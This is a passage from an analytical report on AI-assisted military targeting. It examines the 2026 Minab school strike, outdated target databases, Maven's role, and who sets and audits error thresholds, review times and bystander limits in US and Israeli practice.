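| 2017–2018 | Images show a play area, a football pitch and brightly painted walls | No correction |
| 2019 | The building is in use as a school | An analyst records the change in a separate tool |
| 2020–2025 | More walls go up in 2022, around a neighbouring clinic | Staff review the site several times without correcting the entry |
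| February 2026 | Children are in class | The database still lists a military site |

The entry for 2019 comes from a June 2026 Bloomberg story by Katrina Manson. According to a Russian translation, InoSMI's *Обо всем знали* (2026), the analyst was studying possible future targets and noticed that a site recorded as a naval base now held a school. The analyst noted this in a tool that had no link to the official target database, so the note never reached commanders. The New York Times had earlier reported that the analyst told one other person. An official also told the Associated Press that one analyst had identified the school up to seven years earlier and that the people who developed targets didn't know. The three news organisations agree on the main point, although they may share some unnamed sources.

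The official database, MIDB, dates from the 1980s and depends on manual entry. The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), the Pentagon's intelligence service, runs it. Each site has a number and an organisation responsible for keeping its information current. A person familiar with the process told the Washington Post that for Minab this was probably either the DIA or the intelligence staff of Central Command. That person thought the volume of data could have overwhelmed the staff.

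The Minab entry was not the only old one. Manson's sources said that at least two databases in which analysts comment on images had never been connected to MIDB. In the mid-2010s, some target data for Syria was 10 to 20 years out of date. When relations with North Korea worsened in 2017, the intelligence agencies began updating several thousand old targets there, and the most important updates took more than a year. A replacement for MIDB, called MARS, is years late. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises the same reporting, adds that the US Government Accountability Office pointed out long-standing deficiencies in 2020.

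It is less certain which military label the building carried. In March, one person told the Post that it was on the target list as a factory. Another said that an arms depot in the same area was on the list, but didn't know whether the missiles had hit the wrong building or planners had mistaken the school for the depot. Later accounts describe a naval site. The cause of the error matters for prevention, because fresh images would correct an outdated label but might not reveal that a planner had attached the right label to the wrong coordinates. The later reporting suggests an outdated label, since the official who spoke to the Associated Press said target developers did not know that the building was a school.

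### Warnings about old data

The most serious allegation is that, in the days before the war, senior commanders bypassed warnings that intelligence on potential targets in Iran was severely out of date. *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, a July 2026 CNN report by Cohen, says the warnings were in the databases and commanders approved strikes anyway, including the one that hit the school. Two of CNN's sources said they did so for "expediency", in a rush to supply targets for the start of the war.

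If CNN's report is right, somebody saw a warning from the software or its database that the file might be out of date, and a person with authority decided not to check. But CNN's sources are anonymous, and the report does not give the wording of the warnings. A notice that nobody had reviewed the Minab file since 2019 would be much more damning than a general banner that appeared on half of the files in the country.

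Other reporting is compatible with the allegation but weaker. Three people who know how the US military vets targets told the Post that, given the speed of the campaign, the military may not have rechecked older targets. US doctrine includes an optional step, target vetting, in which analysts test the accuracy of the intelligence behind a target nomination. A former senior intelligence official called it unthinkable that a commander would skip this step for the first day of a new campaign. Central Command reviewed targets before the war, according to The Decoder, but it is unclear whether anyone requested the optional vetting.

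Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, reports that reviewers usually check a planned target again 24 to 48 hours before a strike. If something looks odd, they can ask for computer vision software to compare old and new satellite images. The New York Times reported that the targeting staff were using images nobody had updated for seven years. A reviewer who saw only an old image would have had little reason to ask for the comparison.

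If an analyst needed ten minutes to compare one recent image with a target's file and search for the site on a public map, checking 1,000 targets would take 167 hours, or one working day for 21 analysts. The refresh of North Korean targets took far longer because it involved collecting new images and other intelligence. But at Minab the images already existed, and Reuters found the school in Iranian business listings. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first led Project Maven, said there was no excuse for a command that failed to verify its intelligence. He also described targeting as a dying career in which he could barely find people by 2017, so 21 spare analysts may have been hard to find.

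Commanders were under time pressure, but not the kind faced by the captain of the Vincennes, who thought an aircraft was about to attack him. The United States and Israel chose when to start the war, and buildings on a naval base don't move, so commanders could have left the sites with the oldest files until the second or third day. Waiting would have given up some surprise and might have let the Guard move equipment out. These are real military disadvantages, and a commander might reasonably accept some risk to avoid them, but could hardly do so reasonably without knowing which files were old.

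The warnings also matter legally. The rule that a school counts as civilian "in case of doubt" offers little protection when nobody doubts the target. A commander who has read that the intelligence is out of date has a reason for doubt, and the duty to take feasible precautions then requires more than rereading the file. Human Rights Watch (2026) called for an investigation into whether the attackers should have known about the school and expected children and teachers to be there that morning. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) reports that a UN mission has since cited grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime. A commander who honestly took the building for a naval facility did not intend to kill children, so a prosecution would probably depend on what the warnings said and who read them.

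### The morning of 28 February

The first bombs fell on Tehran at about 9:40. Staff at the school decided to send the children home and began phoning parents. At 10:15, state media announced that schools across the country would close. Many families were still on their way when the missiles hit.

The provincial governor put the strike at around 10:45, but a later time is much better supported. According to the monitoring group Airwars (2026), a teacher who survived said the first missile hit the school's steps at about 11:16, a news outlet gave 11:20, and the first social media posts appeared shortly after 11:30. A father who was waiting at the door told the Post that he had arrived at around 11:20.

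Most accounts describe two missiles hitting the school less than a minute apart, although Iran's education ministry counted three. A Red Crescent doctor said that after the first explosion the principal moved a group of pupils into the prayer room, and the second missile hit that part of the building. The strikes also hit other buildings in the compound, and the Associated Press counted at least five in all.

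The evidence that the United States fired the missiles is strong, although the government has never formally accepted responsibility. Eight munitions experts identified a Tomahawk cruise missile in a video of a strike on a building near the school. The US Navy fires Tomahawks, and neither Iran nor Israel has any. Human Rights Watch concluded that the weapons were accurate, guided munitions that had not gone astray. In March, Barnes, Schmitt and colleagues reported in The New York Times that a military inquiry had found the United States responsible (*US at fault in strike on Shajarah Tayyebeh school in Iran*). Bowman, Lonsdorf and Brumfiel (2026) reported the same finding, citing a US official, in *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school*.

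President Trump first suggested that Iran might have carried out the strike. In June he said "I don't think it was us", and in July he conceded that old intelligence or an American mistake was possible. The head of Central Command, Admiral Brad Cooper, went a little further and testified that the incident "correlated" with a US attack.

The death counts have changed over time.

| Source | Killed | Children among them |
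|---|---|---|
| Iranian state media, as the Washington Post cited them in March | At least 175 | No separate figure |
| Iranian state media, as Cohen cited them in July | 182 | 168 |
| Prosecutor of Minab County, April | 156 | 120 pupils |
| Airwars, October | At least 157 | 123 |

Airwars has the most reliable count because its researchers matched every death in their minimum to a name. The prosecutor's number is close to it. His number is more credible because he revised it down from 168, the figure Iran's government had used in its propaganda. His total includes a six-month-old fetus. The UN mission also reported 157 deaths. The strike also injured between 95 and 111 people.

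US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. If the school was the only mistake among them, the share of wrong targets that day was under 0.1 percent, which would be an excellent result in a test. There may also have been other mistakes that attracted less attention. The earlier model of civilian deaths assumed that each mistaken strike targets one person. When the target is a building, the formula has to count everyone inside, so an error rate for buildings is a poor measure of harm unless it is weighted by how many people were in them.

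### Whether AI was to blame

Two weeks after the strike, former military officials and people familiar with the campaign told Albergotti that humans were at fault. People had compiled the target list over decades and had missed the new walls and separate entrance or failed to record them. According to Albergotti, AI would have been unlikely to make this error, because software can take in more information and a simple internet search would have found the school. A former senior defence official also warned the Post against assuming that Maven or generative AI was involved, and said he would be surprised if the site had not already been on a target list.

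The 2019 note, which became public later, supports their account of where the error began. An analyst was studying the site as a possible target long before Maven had its current form. The claim that AI would have caught the mistake is harder to accept, because US forces were using an AI system that morning and it missed the error. Software can catch such an error by comparing images or searching the web only if somebody has built that check and turned it on.

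Bloomberg's September investigation gave AI a larger role. Officials involved in the Pentagon's unreleased review said that overreliance on AI had contributed to the strike, along with flawed intelligence, outdated images and cuts to the staff who work on civilian harm. Erfan's headline, that the Pentagon "blames AI", goes too far, because the officials listed several causes and the Pentagon itself has not assigned blame.

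"Overreliance on AI" could mean several things, with different evidence for each. One is that Maven proposed the school. EconoTimes says Bloomberg reported that Maven recommended the site, and the Post had reported in March that the system suggested targets for the campaign, supplied their coordinates and ranked the targets by importance. But if the database already listed the school as a naval building, Maven was repeating an old nomination and ranking it. The site might have been on the first day's target list without any software.

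It could also mean that Maven made the pace possible. Staff used it to build and vet lists of proposed targets, among other tasks, in minutes rather than hours. This is plausible, and a better argument than the claim about nomination, since a smaller attack might have left Minab for later or given somebody time to look at a new picture. But it can't be proved without knowing how high the site ranked. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) quotes Larry Lewis, the civilian-harm specialist formerly at CNA, who said that in his experience such deaths often came from "false assumptions that go unchallenged". He said AI can speed up that kind of error if it merely copies what staff already do.

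Staff may have relied on Maven for a check it was not making. Bloomberg's sources said that some Central Command staff expected the system to flag old or inconsistent intelligence, and that it flagged nothing for Minab. Participants in the aircraft experiments showed automation bias by following wrong advice, whereas the staff reportedly treated the absence of a warning as reassurance.

The absence of an alert can mislead an officer who misunderstands what the software checks. Suppose that 3.4 percent of files are out of date, and he believes that the software catches four in five of them and never raises a false alarm. When no alert appears, he should conclude that the chance of an outdated file is only 0.7 percent. If the software doesn't look for outdated files at all, the chance is still 3.4 percent. On a list of 1,000 targets, he would expect about seven outdated files to remain, but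 there would be 34. He might reasonably skip a manual check because he was wrong about what the software does.

Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, and that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies". This disclaimer is fair as a description of who owns the database. It also suggests that the staff who expected an alert had misunderstood the product, and somebody should have told them. Whether that was the job of Palantir, the Pentagon's Maven office or Central Command depends on contracts and training that are not public. The only evidence that staff expected an alert comes from Bloomberg's anonymous sources, and the number who did is unknown.

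The US version of Maven also included Anthropic's language model, Claude. People familiar with the system said Claude processed and summarised documents. None of these reports describes what, if anything, Claude did with the Minab file, so the evidence does not support claims that a chatbot chose the school.

The Pentagon has said little except that the investigation continues, and O'Connor reports that it had still not published its findings on 26 November. In March Cooper said that humans always make the final decision on what to shoot. David Petraeus, a retired general who once held Cooper's post, said in October that he believed a human had made the final call at Minab. They may well be right, but that doesn't settle the dispute, because the person who approved the strike would have seen a file in which all the information marked the building as military, since it all came from the same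 old entry.

### Changes to Maven and to target review

In September 2026 Bloomberg reported that Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir had made dozens of changes to the system. The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike* summarises the changes. Maven can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag anomalies and inconsistencies, and help analysts judge whether a building is in military or civilian use. Analysts also get more open-source information about civilian activity nearby. Central Command has tightened its procedures for reviewing and refreshing planned targets before a strike.

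These changes suit the Minab case well, because a program that compared the Minab entry with recent images, business listings or an online map would have had a good chance of detecting a school with a football pitch. Palantir describes the new functions as a way to find errors "that human review missed". They are roughly the check that some staff reportedly thought they already had. Somebody did ask for these functions, although Lewis told O'Connor that militaries rarely ask for features that prevent civilian harm and so don't get them.

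No one has published a test of how well the new checks work, but by a rough calculation, the workload could be manageable. If the checks caught four in five outdated files and wrongly flagged 5 percent of the sound ones, they would raise about 75 alerts on a list of 1,000 targets with 34 outdated files. Twenty-seven of the alerts would be correct, and the checks would miss the other seven outdated files. Analysts would need about 150 hours to resolve the alerts at two hours each.

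Those seven would probably be the hard ones. A family that has moved into a disused barracks leaves no business listing, and a new clinic in a village may not be on any map. The check also needs evidence that doesn't come from the old entry. If Maven compares a file with a seven-year-old image, the two will match. To measure the catch rate accurately, testers would have to plant files for sites they know have changed use, and compare Maven's alerts with what is on the ground.

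An alert also does no good if commanders ignore it. In Bloomberg's account the staff lacked a warning, and better software addresses that. But CNN reported that the databases already contained warnings and senior officers bypassed them, in which case commanders could bypass new ones too. The tighter review procedures might prevent this, but only if a planned strike has to wait until someone has updated the file, and the public summary doesn't say whether it does.

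Maven also cannot correct the official database, according to Pentagon officials, who stress that it does not select or remove targets by itself. If Maven flags a school and an analyst takes it off the list for tomorrow's strikes, MIDB will still list the site as a naval base until somebody changes the entry by hand. Until then, planners who use other tools will find the old label. Manson reported that the Pentagon's targeting doctrine, revised in April 2026, calls for shared, standardised intelligence and warns against relying on local databases. The analyst who spotted the school in 2019 had recorded it in a local database.

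## Who sets each threshold

In the Minab case, the Defense Intelligence Agency ran the database, Central Command reviewed the targets, the Pentagon's Maven office oversaw the software and Palantir built it. Any of them could have pressed for a rule that target files expire after a set number of years, but no public record shows that any did. Other thresholds can also go unset, or somebody junior may set one without realising how much depends on it. The table shows who reportedly sets each threshold.

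| Threshold | United States | Israel | Public record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score cut-off | Unknown | Intelligence staff | None |
| Accepted wrong share | Unknown | "The army", with no name attached | None |
| Review procedure | Joint Chiefs of Staff and regional commands | Headquarters on paper, units in practice | An old US manual and a short Israeli summary |
| Bystander limit | President, defence secretary and regional commanders, until 2018 | Military leadership | Old US instructions, and leaks from Israel |
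| Certainty about the target | President and defence secretary | Supreme Court, in general terms | Some US rules, partly blacked out, and the Israeli judgment |
| Permission to skip a check | Depends on the check | Unknown | A US rule for autonomous weapons |

Where it is "unknown" who set a threshold, somebody still chose one, because software that turns scores into a list needs a cut-off. They may have done so only by leaving a default setting alone.

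### Cut-offs and accepted error

The best evidence about who sets the threshold comes from Israel. In his 2023 lecture, the head of Unit 8200's AI centre said that "we" determine it, which suggests that intelligence staff and their data scientists chose it. If the officer B. is right that thresholds were lowered, officers under pressure could change a threshold that specialists had chosen, and +972 Magazine reports no written order allowing this.

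No account names the person who accepted that 10 percent of Lavender's list was wrong. +972's sources say only that the army approved it. The military denies keeping such a list and has published no approval. Without a named approver, nobody has to explain why 10 percent was acceptable or whether the approval still applied after the cut-off fell.

It is harder to tell who sets thresholds on the American side. Wolf compares the stages of AI-assisted targeting with existing US and NATO doctrine. Rules of engagement may guide the choice of method for classifying targets, and target selection standards may determine which features to look for. Commanders and their staffs write these documents, but an engineer still has to turn a feature such as "carries weapons for the group" into a score.

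The Joint Chiefs of Staff also have a manual on identifying and approving targets. *Joint Chiefs Urge “Due Diligence” in Targeting the Enemy* (Aftergood, 2016) describes a disclosed 230-page version, which warns in bold type that careless target development can have "negative strategic repercussions". That version predates Project Maven, so it is a poor guide to how American staff handle software scores now.

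International law puts much of the responsibility on commanders. Wolf quotes the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, which held that a commander must set up an effective system to collect and evaluate information about potential targets. A commander can let an engineer choose between a cut-off of 80 and one of 90, but she can hardly meet this duty if she doesn't know about the choice. The engineer's own duty is less clear, because Additional Protocol I addresses "those who plan or decide upon an attack", and he may have set the cut-off months before anyone planned one.

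### American strike authority since 2025

The US government has left more decisions about strikes to officers since February 2025, when Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth eased the limits on strikes outside conventional battlefields. *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026) cites more than a dozen current and former national security personnel who said the administration had lowered the authorisation level for lethal force and broadened the categories of target.

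The lower authorisation level changes who applies a standard. Under the broader categories, fewer strikes count as mistakes, because if the government lets troops attack a new class of people, strikes on them are no longer recorded as errors.

A good argument for delegation is that an officer close to the operation often has fresher information than the defence secretary and can act before the target leaves. Peter Gersten's account of the campaign against Islamic State supports this, since every time he asked, his superior told him to use his own judgment.

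The drawback is that nobody may be tracking the total number of bystander deaths. Suppose 20 officers each approve five strikes a day, with an average of three bystander deaths per strike. Each officer has accepted 15 deaths a day, which may be defensible strike by strike, but together they have accepted 300. Only somebody above them can see that number and ask whether the campaign justifies it. Israel's short-lived daily cap on the number of civilians endangered addressed the total.

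Hegseth has responded to worries about AI by telling a Senate committee, "We follow the law and humans make decisions," according to CNN. CNN also reports that the law makes commanders responsible for lethal decisions but does not explicitly limit where in the kill chain they may use AI. Hegseth's answer therefore leaves open how senior the human must be and how much that person must know about the target.

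### Whether Directive 3000.09 covers target lists

The Pentagon's best-known policy in this area, Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (January 2023), requires three senior officials to approve most lethal autonomous weapons before formal development and again before troops receive them. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs take part in both reviews. The under secretary for research joins them for the first, and the under secretary for acquisition joins them for the second. The deputy defence secretary can waive these reviews "in cases of urgent military need".

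A program that only suggests targets would probably be exempt from this process. The directive covers only weapon systems, and it is hard to call Maven a weapon if a person approves each target and an aircraft drops the bomb. Even if the Pentagon treated Maven as part of a weapon, it would probably count as "semi-autonomous". That category includes weapons whose software points out possible targets or ranks selected ones, as long as an operator keeps control over which targets to attack.

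Semi-autonomous weapons still need testing, operator training and a legal review, but not the approval of the three officials. The directive doesn't specify how much control the operator must keep, so an officer who spends 20 seconds on each name formally has control.

The directive's wording also fits weapons that go astray better than target lists that include the wrong people. It is meant to reduce "unintended engagements", meaning the use of force against people or objects that commanders did not intend to target. If an army kills the motorcycle mechanic because his score was 83, its commander did intend to target him. She would no doubt reply that she never intended to target a civilian, but the drafters were probably thinking of a missile that selects the wrong vehicle.

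The directive sets no figures for acceptable error. It requires tests to give "sufficient confidence" in a weapon and the risk of unintended engagements to fall to "acceptable levels". But it makes the under secretary for research responsible for overseeing work on "minimum thresholds of risk and reliability" for autonomy in weapons. The under secretary's office could therefore propose numbers, and the Pentagon could give it the same task for target lists.

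An approved autonomous weapon needs a new review if its algorithms or intended targets change substantially. A similar rule would be useful for decision-support systems that produce target lists. Under such a rule, the Israeli army would have needed new approval for Lavender when the army reportedly widened its definition of a Hamas operative.

Maven is in use in every US regional command, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026), so the gap is large. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the directive should cover the software that directs weapons as well as the weapons. But its proposed definition includes only software that can select and engage targets "without further intervention by a human operator", which would still leave out a list that people approve name by name. Elsewhere the paper says the directive should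 cover any software agent whose actions can lead to a kill. That broader version would close the gap, but it might also cover weather forecasts and fuel planning.

The directive may already be out of date. On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which gave the Pentagon 90 days to update it and ordered annual reviews after that. It is unclear whether the Pentagon met the 3 September deadline. The memorandum is mainly about adopting AI faster. It also requires rigorous testing and orders standard test methods for national security AI, but it sets no error rate. A classified annex was due at the same time as the new directive, so some of the rules may be secret.

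Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat and Marine Corps veteran, objected to the short deadline. In a letter described in DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026), he warned that weaker reviews could lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths. He also asked how the new version would guard against the risks of targeting recommendations from decision support systems. He was right to ask, since the 2023 text barely deals with them.

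### Israeli orders and the role of lawyers

According to The New York Times, Israel's military leadership issued the order on 7 October 2023 that let mid-ranking officers endanger up to 20 civilians per strike. It is unclear whether government ministers approved that limit.

Military lawyers seem to have helped approve the looser limits. An officer in a targeting room, whom +972 calls A., said the army's international law department had never before given such "sweeping approval" for so much harm to bystanders. If A. is right, the lawyers approved a whole category of strikes in advance. The military says officers assess proportionality separately for each strike. Both statements could be true if the officers made those assessments within a limit the lawyers had already approved.

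A fixed limit can take power away from the lawyer advising on a strike, which by Gersten's account was part of its appeal to American commanders. The same could happen in Israel, where a legal adviser who doubts a strike with 12 expected deaths is in a weak position to object if her own department has approved a limit of 20.

Israel's Supreme Court is the only body in the table outside the two armies and their governments. Its 2006 judgment on targeted killings required thoroughly verified information before the army attacks a civilian for taking part in hostilities, and it placed a heavy burden of proof on the army. Lavender's reported 10 percent error rate and 20-second checks are hard to reconcile with that standard, though the judges gave no percentage. The army could argue that members of Hamas's armed wing are not civilians, but that assumes the man on the list is a member, which is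 the point in dispute.

Who gives permission to skip checks is the least documented part of how thresholds are set. The Washington Post reported that the army required fewer human sources, and the military admitted that officers skipped some casualty estimates, but neither identified who gave permission. In the US, officials must ask the deputy secretary before they skip the review of an autonomous weapon, but vetting an individual target is optional. That difference may help explain how commanders could reportedly bypass warnings about old intelligence before the Minab strike.

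### What suppliers control

A company that builds targeting software makes choices that look technical but affect who gets killed. Suppose the software labels everyone who scores above 80 "high confidence". The mechanic, at 83, then looks the same to an analyst as a man who scored 99. In the earlier invented example, 16 percent of the people between 80 and 90 were wrongly listed, compared with 5 percent of those above 90. If the display showed the two groups separately, the analyst would know where to spend her time.

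Defaults matter for the same reason. The customer chooses how far from a target Palantir's tool searches for schools and hospitals, but a busy officer may keep the default distance. If the software can warn about old images but the warning is off by default, many users will never see it.

An army can write its own requirements only if it knows what to ask for. Toh and Ayoub question whether the Pentagon has access to the data it would need to monitor proprietary systems. They also report that industry leaders have a growing role in making policy on how the government buys, tests and oversees the products they sell. It is reasonable to consult suppliers because they know their software best, but letting them help decide how strict the tests should be creates a conflict of interest, since they profit from the sale.

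Contract terms can set a different kind of limit, and in early 2026 the Pentagon and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, disputed who may write them. On 9 January Hegseth ordered a new policy requiring suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their AI models. Anthropic refused to remove contract terms that barred the use of its models in fully autonomous weapons and for mass surveillance of Americans. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) reports that the Pentagon then took unprecedented coercive actions against the company, and the two sides went to court.

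The Pentagon insisted that it should be "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". There is a serious democratic argument for this position, because Congress and the president, unlike a software company, answer to voters for how the country fights. A commander also can't have a supplier withdrawing a tool in the middle of an operation. Anthropic argued that current models were not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons. A supplier may well know more than its customer about how often its model fails, and a company can normally decline to sell a product for a use it considers unsafe.

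Neither of the disputed terms would have stopped the military from using Claude to help suggest targets that people then approved. The two sides disagreed about which uses to prohibit, so a win for either would not have set a cut-off, an error rate or a review time.

The June memorandum favored the government's position. It requires agencies to make sure that no company can disable an AI system that troops depend on, or materially change one without the government's knowledge and approval. As far as the law allows, agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the policy, though exceptions can last up to a year. The law firm Crowell (2026) expects the memorandum's principles to become contract requirements.

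This rule helps protect civilians because a supplier could not quietly lower a cut-off after delivery. But a company that discovered a dangerous fault could not switch the system off either, and would have to persuade an official to act. CSIS would go further and have the military own the software that coordinates drones and other weapons, so that a chief executive's decisions could not affect it. The Pentagon would then control the settings, but officials would still have to decide what they should be.

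### Weapons reviews, UN talks and bills in Congress

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires states to review each new "weapon, means or method of warfare" and determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. Neither the United States nor Israel is a party to the Protocol, although American policy requires a legal review of new weapons.

It is debatable whether a program that suggests targets counts as a means or method of warfare. It probably does when an army relies on it to choose whom to attack, because it then affects civilians at least as much as the choice of bomb does. A state could object that the program only processes information, as maps and filing cabinets do.

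Even a willing reviewer can't settle at the time of purchase whether next year's list will be lawful, because the share of a program's list that is wrong changes with the cut-off and the size of the armed group. This problem seldom arises with a bomb. The reviewer could address it by attaching conditions, such as a lowest permitted cut-off, a named territory and an expiry date. Article 36 neither requires nor prohibits such conditions.

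Diplomats have focused on weapons that attack without a further human decision. A UN group of government experts has discussed these weapons for years, but it works by consensus, so any one state can block an agreement. In September 2025, 42 states told the group that its draft text was a good enough basis for negotiations. The talks mostly don't cover software that leaves the formal decision to a person.

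National and alliance policies are broader but vaguer. The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development site, compares some of them. The British defence ministry refers to "context-appropriate human involvement", NATO to "appropriate levels of judgment and care", and the American directive to "appropriate levels of human judgment". Officers could accept the same wording and still disagree about whether 20 seconds of review is enough.

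The US-led Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy (2023) applies to military AI in general, including target lists. More than 50 states have endorsed it. It calls for senior oversight of high-consequence uses, rigorous testing, and training that reduces automation bias, but it isn't binding. The European Union's AI Act is binding but exempts systems used exclusively for military purposes.

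Congress has come closest to writing rules for decision support. In June 2026 the House Armed Services Committee approved a draft of the annual defence bill that would require the Pentagon to establish or revise guidelines for AI meant to "support, recommend, or materially influence" decisions about using force. The guidelines would cover target development, the choice of weapons and recommendations to attack. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*, Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute called this a "big change". He said conventional planning has built-in checks because it involves many people with different expertise, whereas it is almost impossible to see how an AI system reached a decision.

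The Senate committee's draft is more detailed than the House draft, which leaves more to the Pentagon. Liang reports that the Senate version would require human supervision, a way to intervene, and records of the data and logic behind target selection. It would also create a central store of information on failures and near misses. Such records would let someone check later which threshold applied on a given day. Liang was unsure whether the Senate version would pass Congress.

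Several senators introduced bills, including Adam Schiff's *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026*, on design and safety requirements for autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. A narrower measure, already law, covers notification when the Pentagon waives Directive 3000.09's requirements, as summarised in AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*. It makes waivers more visible without making them harder to obtain.

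None of the treaties, declarations and policies described here sets a maximum error rate or a minimum review time for AI-assisted targeting, and neither limit appears in the published accounts of the two committee drafts.

### Fixed numbers or commanders' judgment

One argument for fixed numbers is that armies already use them. Even without a written rule, a target list has a cut-off and a reviewer has a workload. If a senior person doesn't set these figures in advance, tired officers will set them during a war. A written figure is also harder to change when superiors are demanding targets.

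Enforcing a maximum error rate would take fairly little checking. Suppose an army may use a list only if a random sample shows, with 95 percent confidence, that less than 5 percent of it is wrong. Checkers could approve the list if they found no mistakes in 59 files, or two in 124. In a sample of 300, they could accept up to eight. At Lavender's reported error rate, that sample would have contained about 30 mistakes, so the list would have easily failed.

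A minimum review time caps the number of targets, but the cap does not have to be low. With the 100 reviewers imagined earlier, even a two-hour minimum would not have slowed Israel's early campaign unless the reviewers had rejected more than a fifth of the names.

The main objection is that no single number suits every battle. A maximum error rate of 5 percent would have shut down Patriot, which performed very well against enemy missiles even though 18 percent of its engagements were mistakes. A ten-minute minimum for human review would be absurd for a ship's crew under real attack. Wolf's account of the law also leaves room for judgment, since commanders may consider the military disadvantages of a check when deciding whether it is feasible.

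People also adapt to numerical thresholds in ways that defeat their purpose. An analyst can meet a ten-minute minimum review time by leaving one file open while she reads another. If the maximum error rate is 5 percent, officers may stop looking for mistakes at 4.9 percent. An army could at least make a limit on harm to bystanders harder for an enemy to exploit by keeping the figure secret from everyone except inspectors and those who need it to apply the limit.

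Bill Bender, a retired Air Force general, supports oversight by Congress but worries that controls will stay in place after the technology has improved. The annual review of Directive 3000.09 would help prevent this. Rules can also be relaxed too quickly. Israel's army had a sensible, fixed requirement for the number of human sources, but cut it from two to one when the war began.

These objections are strong against a single threshold for all uses of force but much weaker against one for planned strikes, in which the attacker chooses the time. Directive 3000.09 already makes a similar distinction, exempting supervised systems that defend bases and ships against sudden attacks, while requiring senior review for most other lethal autonomous weapons. Armies could likewise leave self-defence to judgment and set firm minimums for attacks on buildings or on people in their homes.

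For those planned strikes, a good rule would make a named commander sign for the highest share of wrong entries she will accept on each list, and for the checks every file must pass. Her approval would lapse if anyone changed the cut-off, the definition of a target or the territory. She could still choose a bad number, especially under pressure. But if she wrote down 30 percent, a lawyer, a superior or a court could object to that figure and ask her about it.

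## How the thresholds are audited

If a commander signs off on a target list with a limit of 5 percent wrong entries, someone has to check later whether the list stayed within that limit. The table lists the available checks, roughly in the order they happen.

| Check | What it can test | Who does it | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests before use | Score cut-off, wrong share | Military testers | Almost nothing about lists of people |
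| Logs during use | Review time, skipped checks | The unit itself | Nothing |
| Damage assessment | Whether the weapon hit what planners aimed at | Intelligence staff | Selected videos and claims |
| Civilian-casualty inquiry | Identity and casualty forecast, for one strike | The military | A yearly US count, some Israeli findings |
| Inspector general | Whether required procedures exist | The Pentagon's watchdog | Redacted reports |
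| Legislature | Any threshold, if it gets the records | Committees and individual members | Letters, hearings, laws |
| Court | Certainty about the target, for one strike | Judges | Judgments |
| Outside monitor | Civilian deaths | Airwars and similar groups | Case files and totals |

Most of these checks examine a piece of software or a single strike, so very few can measure what share of a whole target list is wrong.

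### Tests and logs

Testing is the only check that can catch a badly chosen threshold before anyone dies. In the United States, each military service tests its own equipment, and a small independent office, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, oversees the tests and reports to Congress. In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office cut from 94 people to about 46, arguing that some of its work was redundant. The services can still run good tests, but fewer outsiders will look at the results. Neither the United States nor Israel has published a test showing what share of the people on a list of nominated targets were wrongly included.

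Auditors also need to know what the thresholds mean. They can't compare two commands' error rates if one command calls "reasonable certainty" what the other calls "probably". Under a 2022 Pentagon plan to reduce civilian harm, the Joint Staff was to standardise the words that intelligence and operations staff use for levels of certainty. The DoD Inspector General (2026), the Pentagon's internal watchdog, concluded that the Joint Staff's work might not fully meet that aim. The Joint Staff asked the inspector general to delete the conclusion. The inspector general also found that regional commands still needed common standards for positive identification.

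Once the software is in use, it could log when an analyst opened a file, what evidence she looked at, the cut-off in force and her decision. Such records would help in disputes like the one over the 20-second checks in Gaza, although an open file doesn't prove that anyone read it. A commander could also use the log to identify the slowest analysts and tell them to hurry up, so the people who check the logs should not also set the quota.

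### From damage assessment to casualty inquiry

In a damage assessment after a strike, analysts study video and intercepted calls to judge whether the weapon worked. If a bomb kills a motorcycle mechanic who was wrongly identified as a target, they will probably record a success, because they compare the result with the plan, which was to kill him. They can find that the strike destroyed the wrong house, but they seldom find that the target was misidentified.

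A civilian-casualty inquiry is supposed to go further. The Pentagon's *Annual Report on Civilian Casualties in Connection with United States Military Operations* describes the procedure. A command receives a report of harm from its own troops, a charity, a journalist or social media. Staff look for a US operation that fits the time and place, and may recommend closing the case if they find none. If they find one, assessors who were not directly involved in the strike decide whether it "more likely than not" harmed civilians. A commander then approves the assessment or sends it back.

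That standard of proof is sensible, but the published results are limited. The Pentagon counted 153 civilians killed and 243 injured in 2025, all in three strikes on Yemen in April. It had counted two killed in 2024, according to Singh and Ali (2026). In February 2026 Central Command was still assessing 15 other incidents in Yemen. The units involved in the three strikes neither visited the sites nor interviewed witnesses, because the areas were contested.

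The count also contains an unresolved contradiction. For the strike near Saada, the table gives 68 killed and 47 injured, while the text gives 47 killed and 68 injured. The total of 153 deaths uses the table's figure. If the text is right, the three strikes killed 132 people.

The Department of War does not give the cause of any of the three incidents. Readers can't tell whether the dead were bystanders or people mistaken for fighters, how many deaths planners had forecast, or whether software had suggested the target. The figures show a great deal of harm, but readers can't use them to test any of the thresholds that allowed it.

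Even a survivor who makes a claim may learn very little. In 2019, US helicopters hit a vehicle carrying three men near Barisha, Syria. The US military rejected a claim by one of them, Barakat. Shabibi reports that the military opened a second review after an investigation by the broadcaster NPR and still has not released it.

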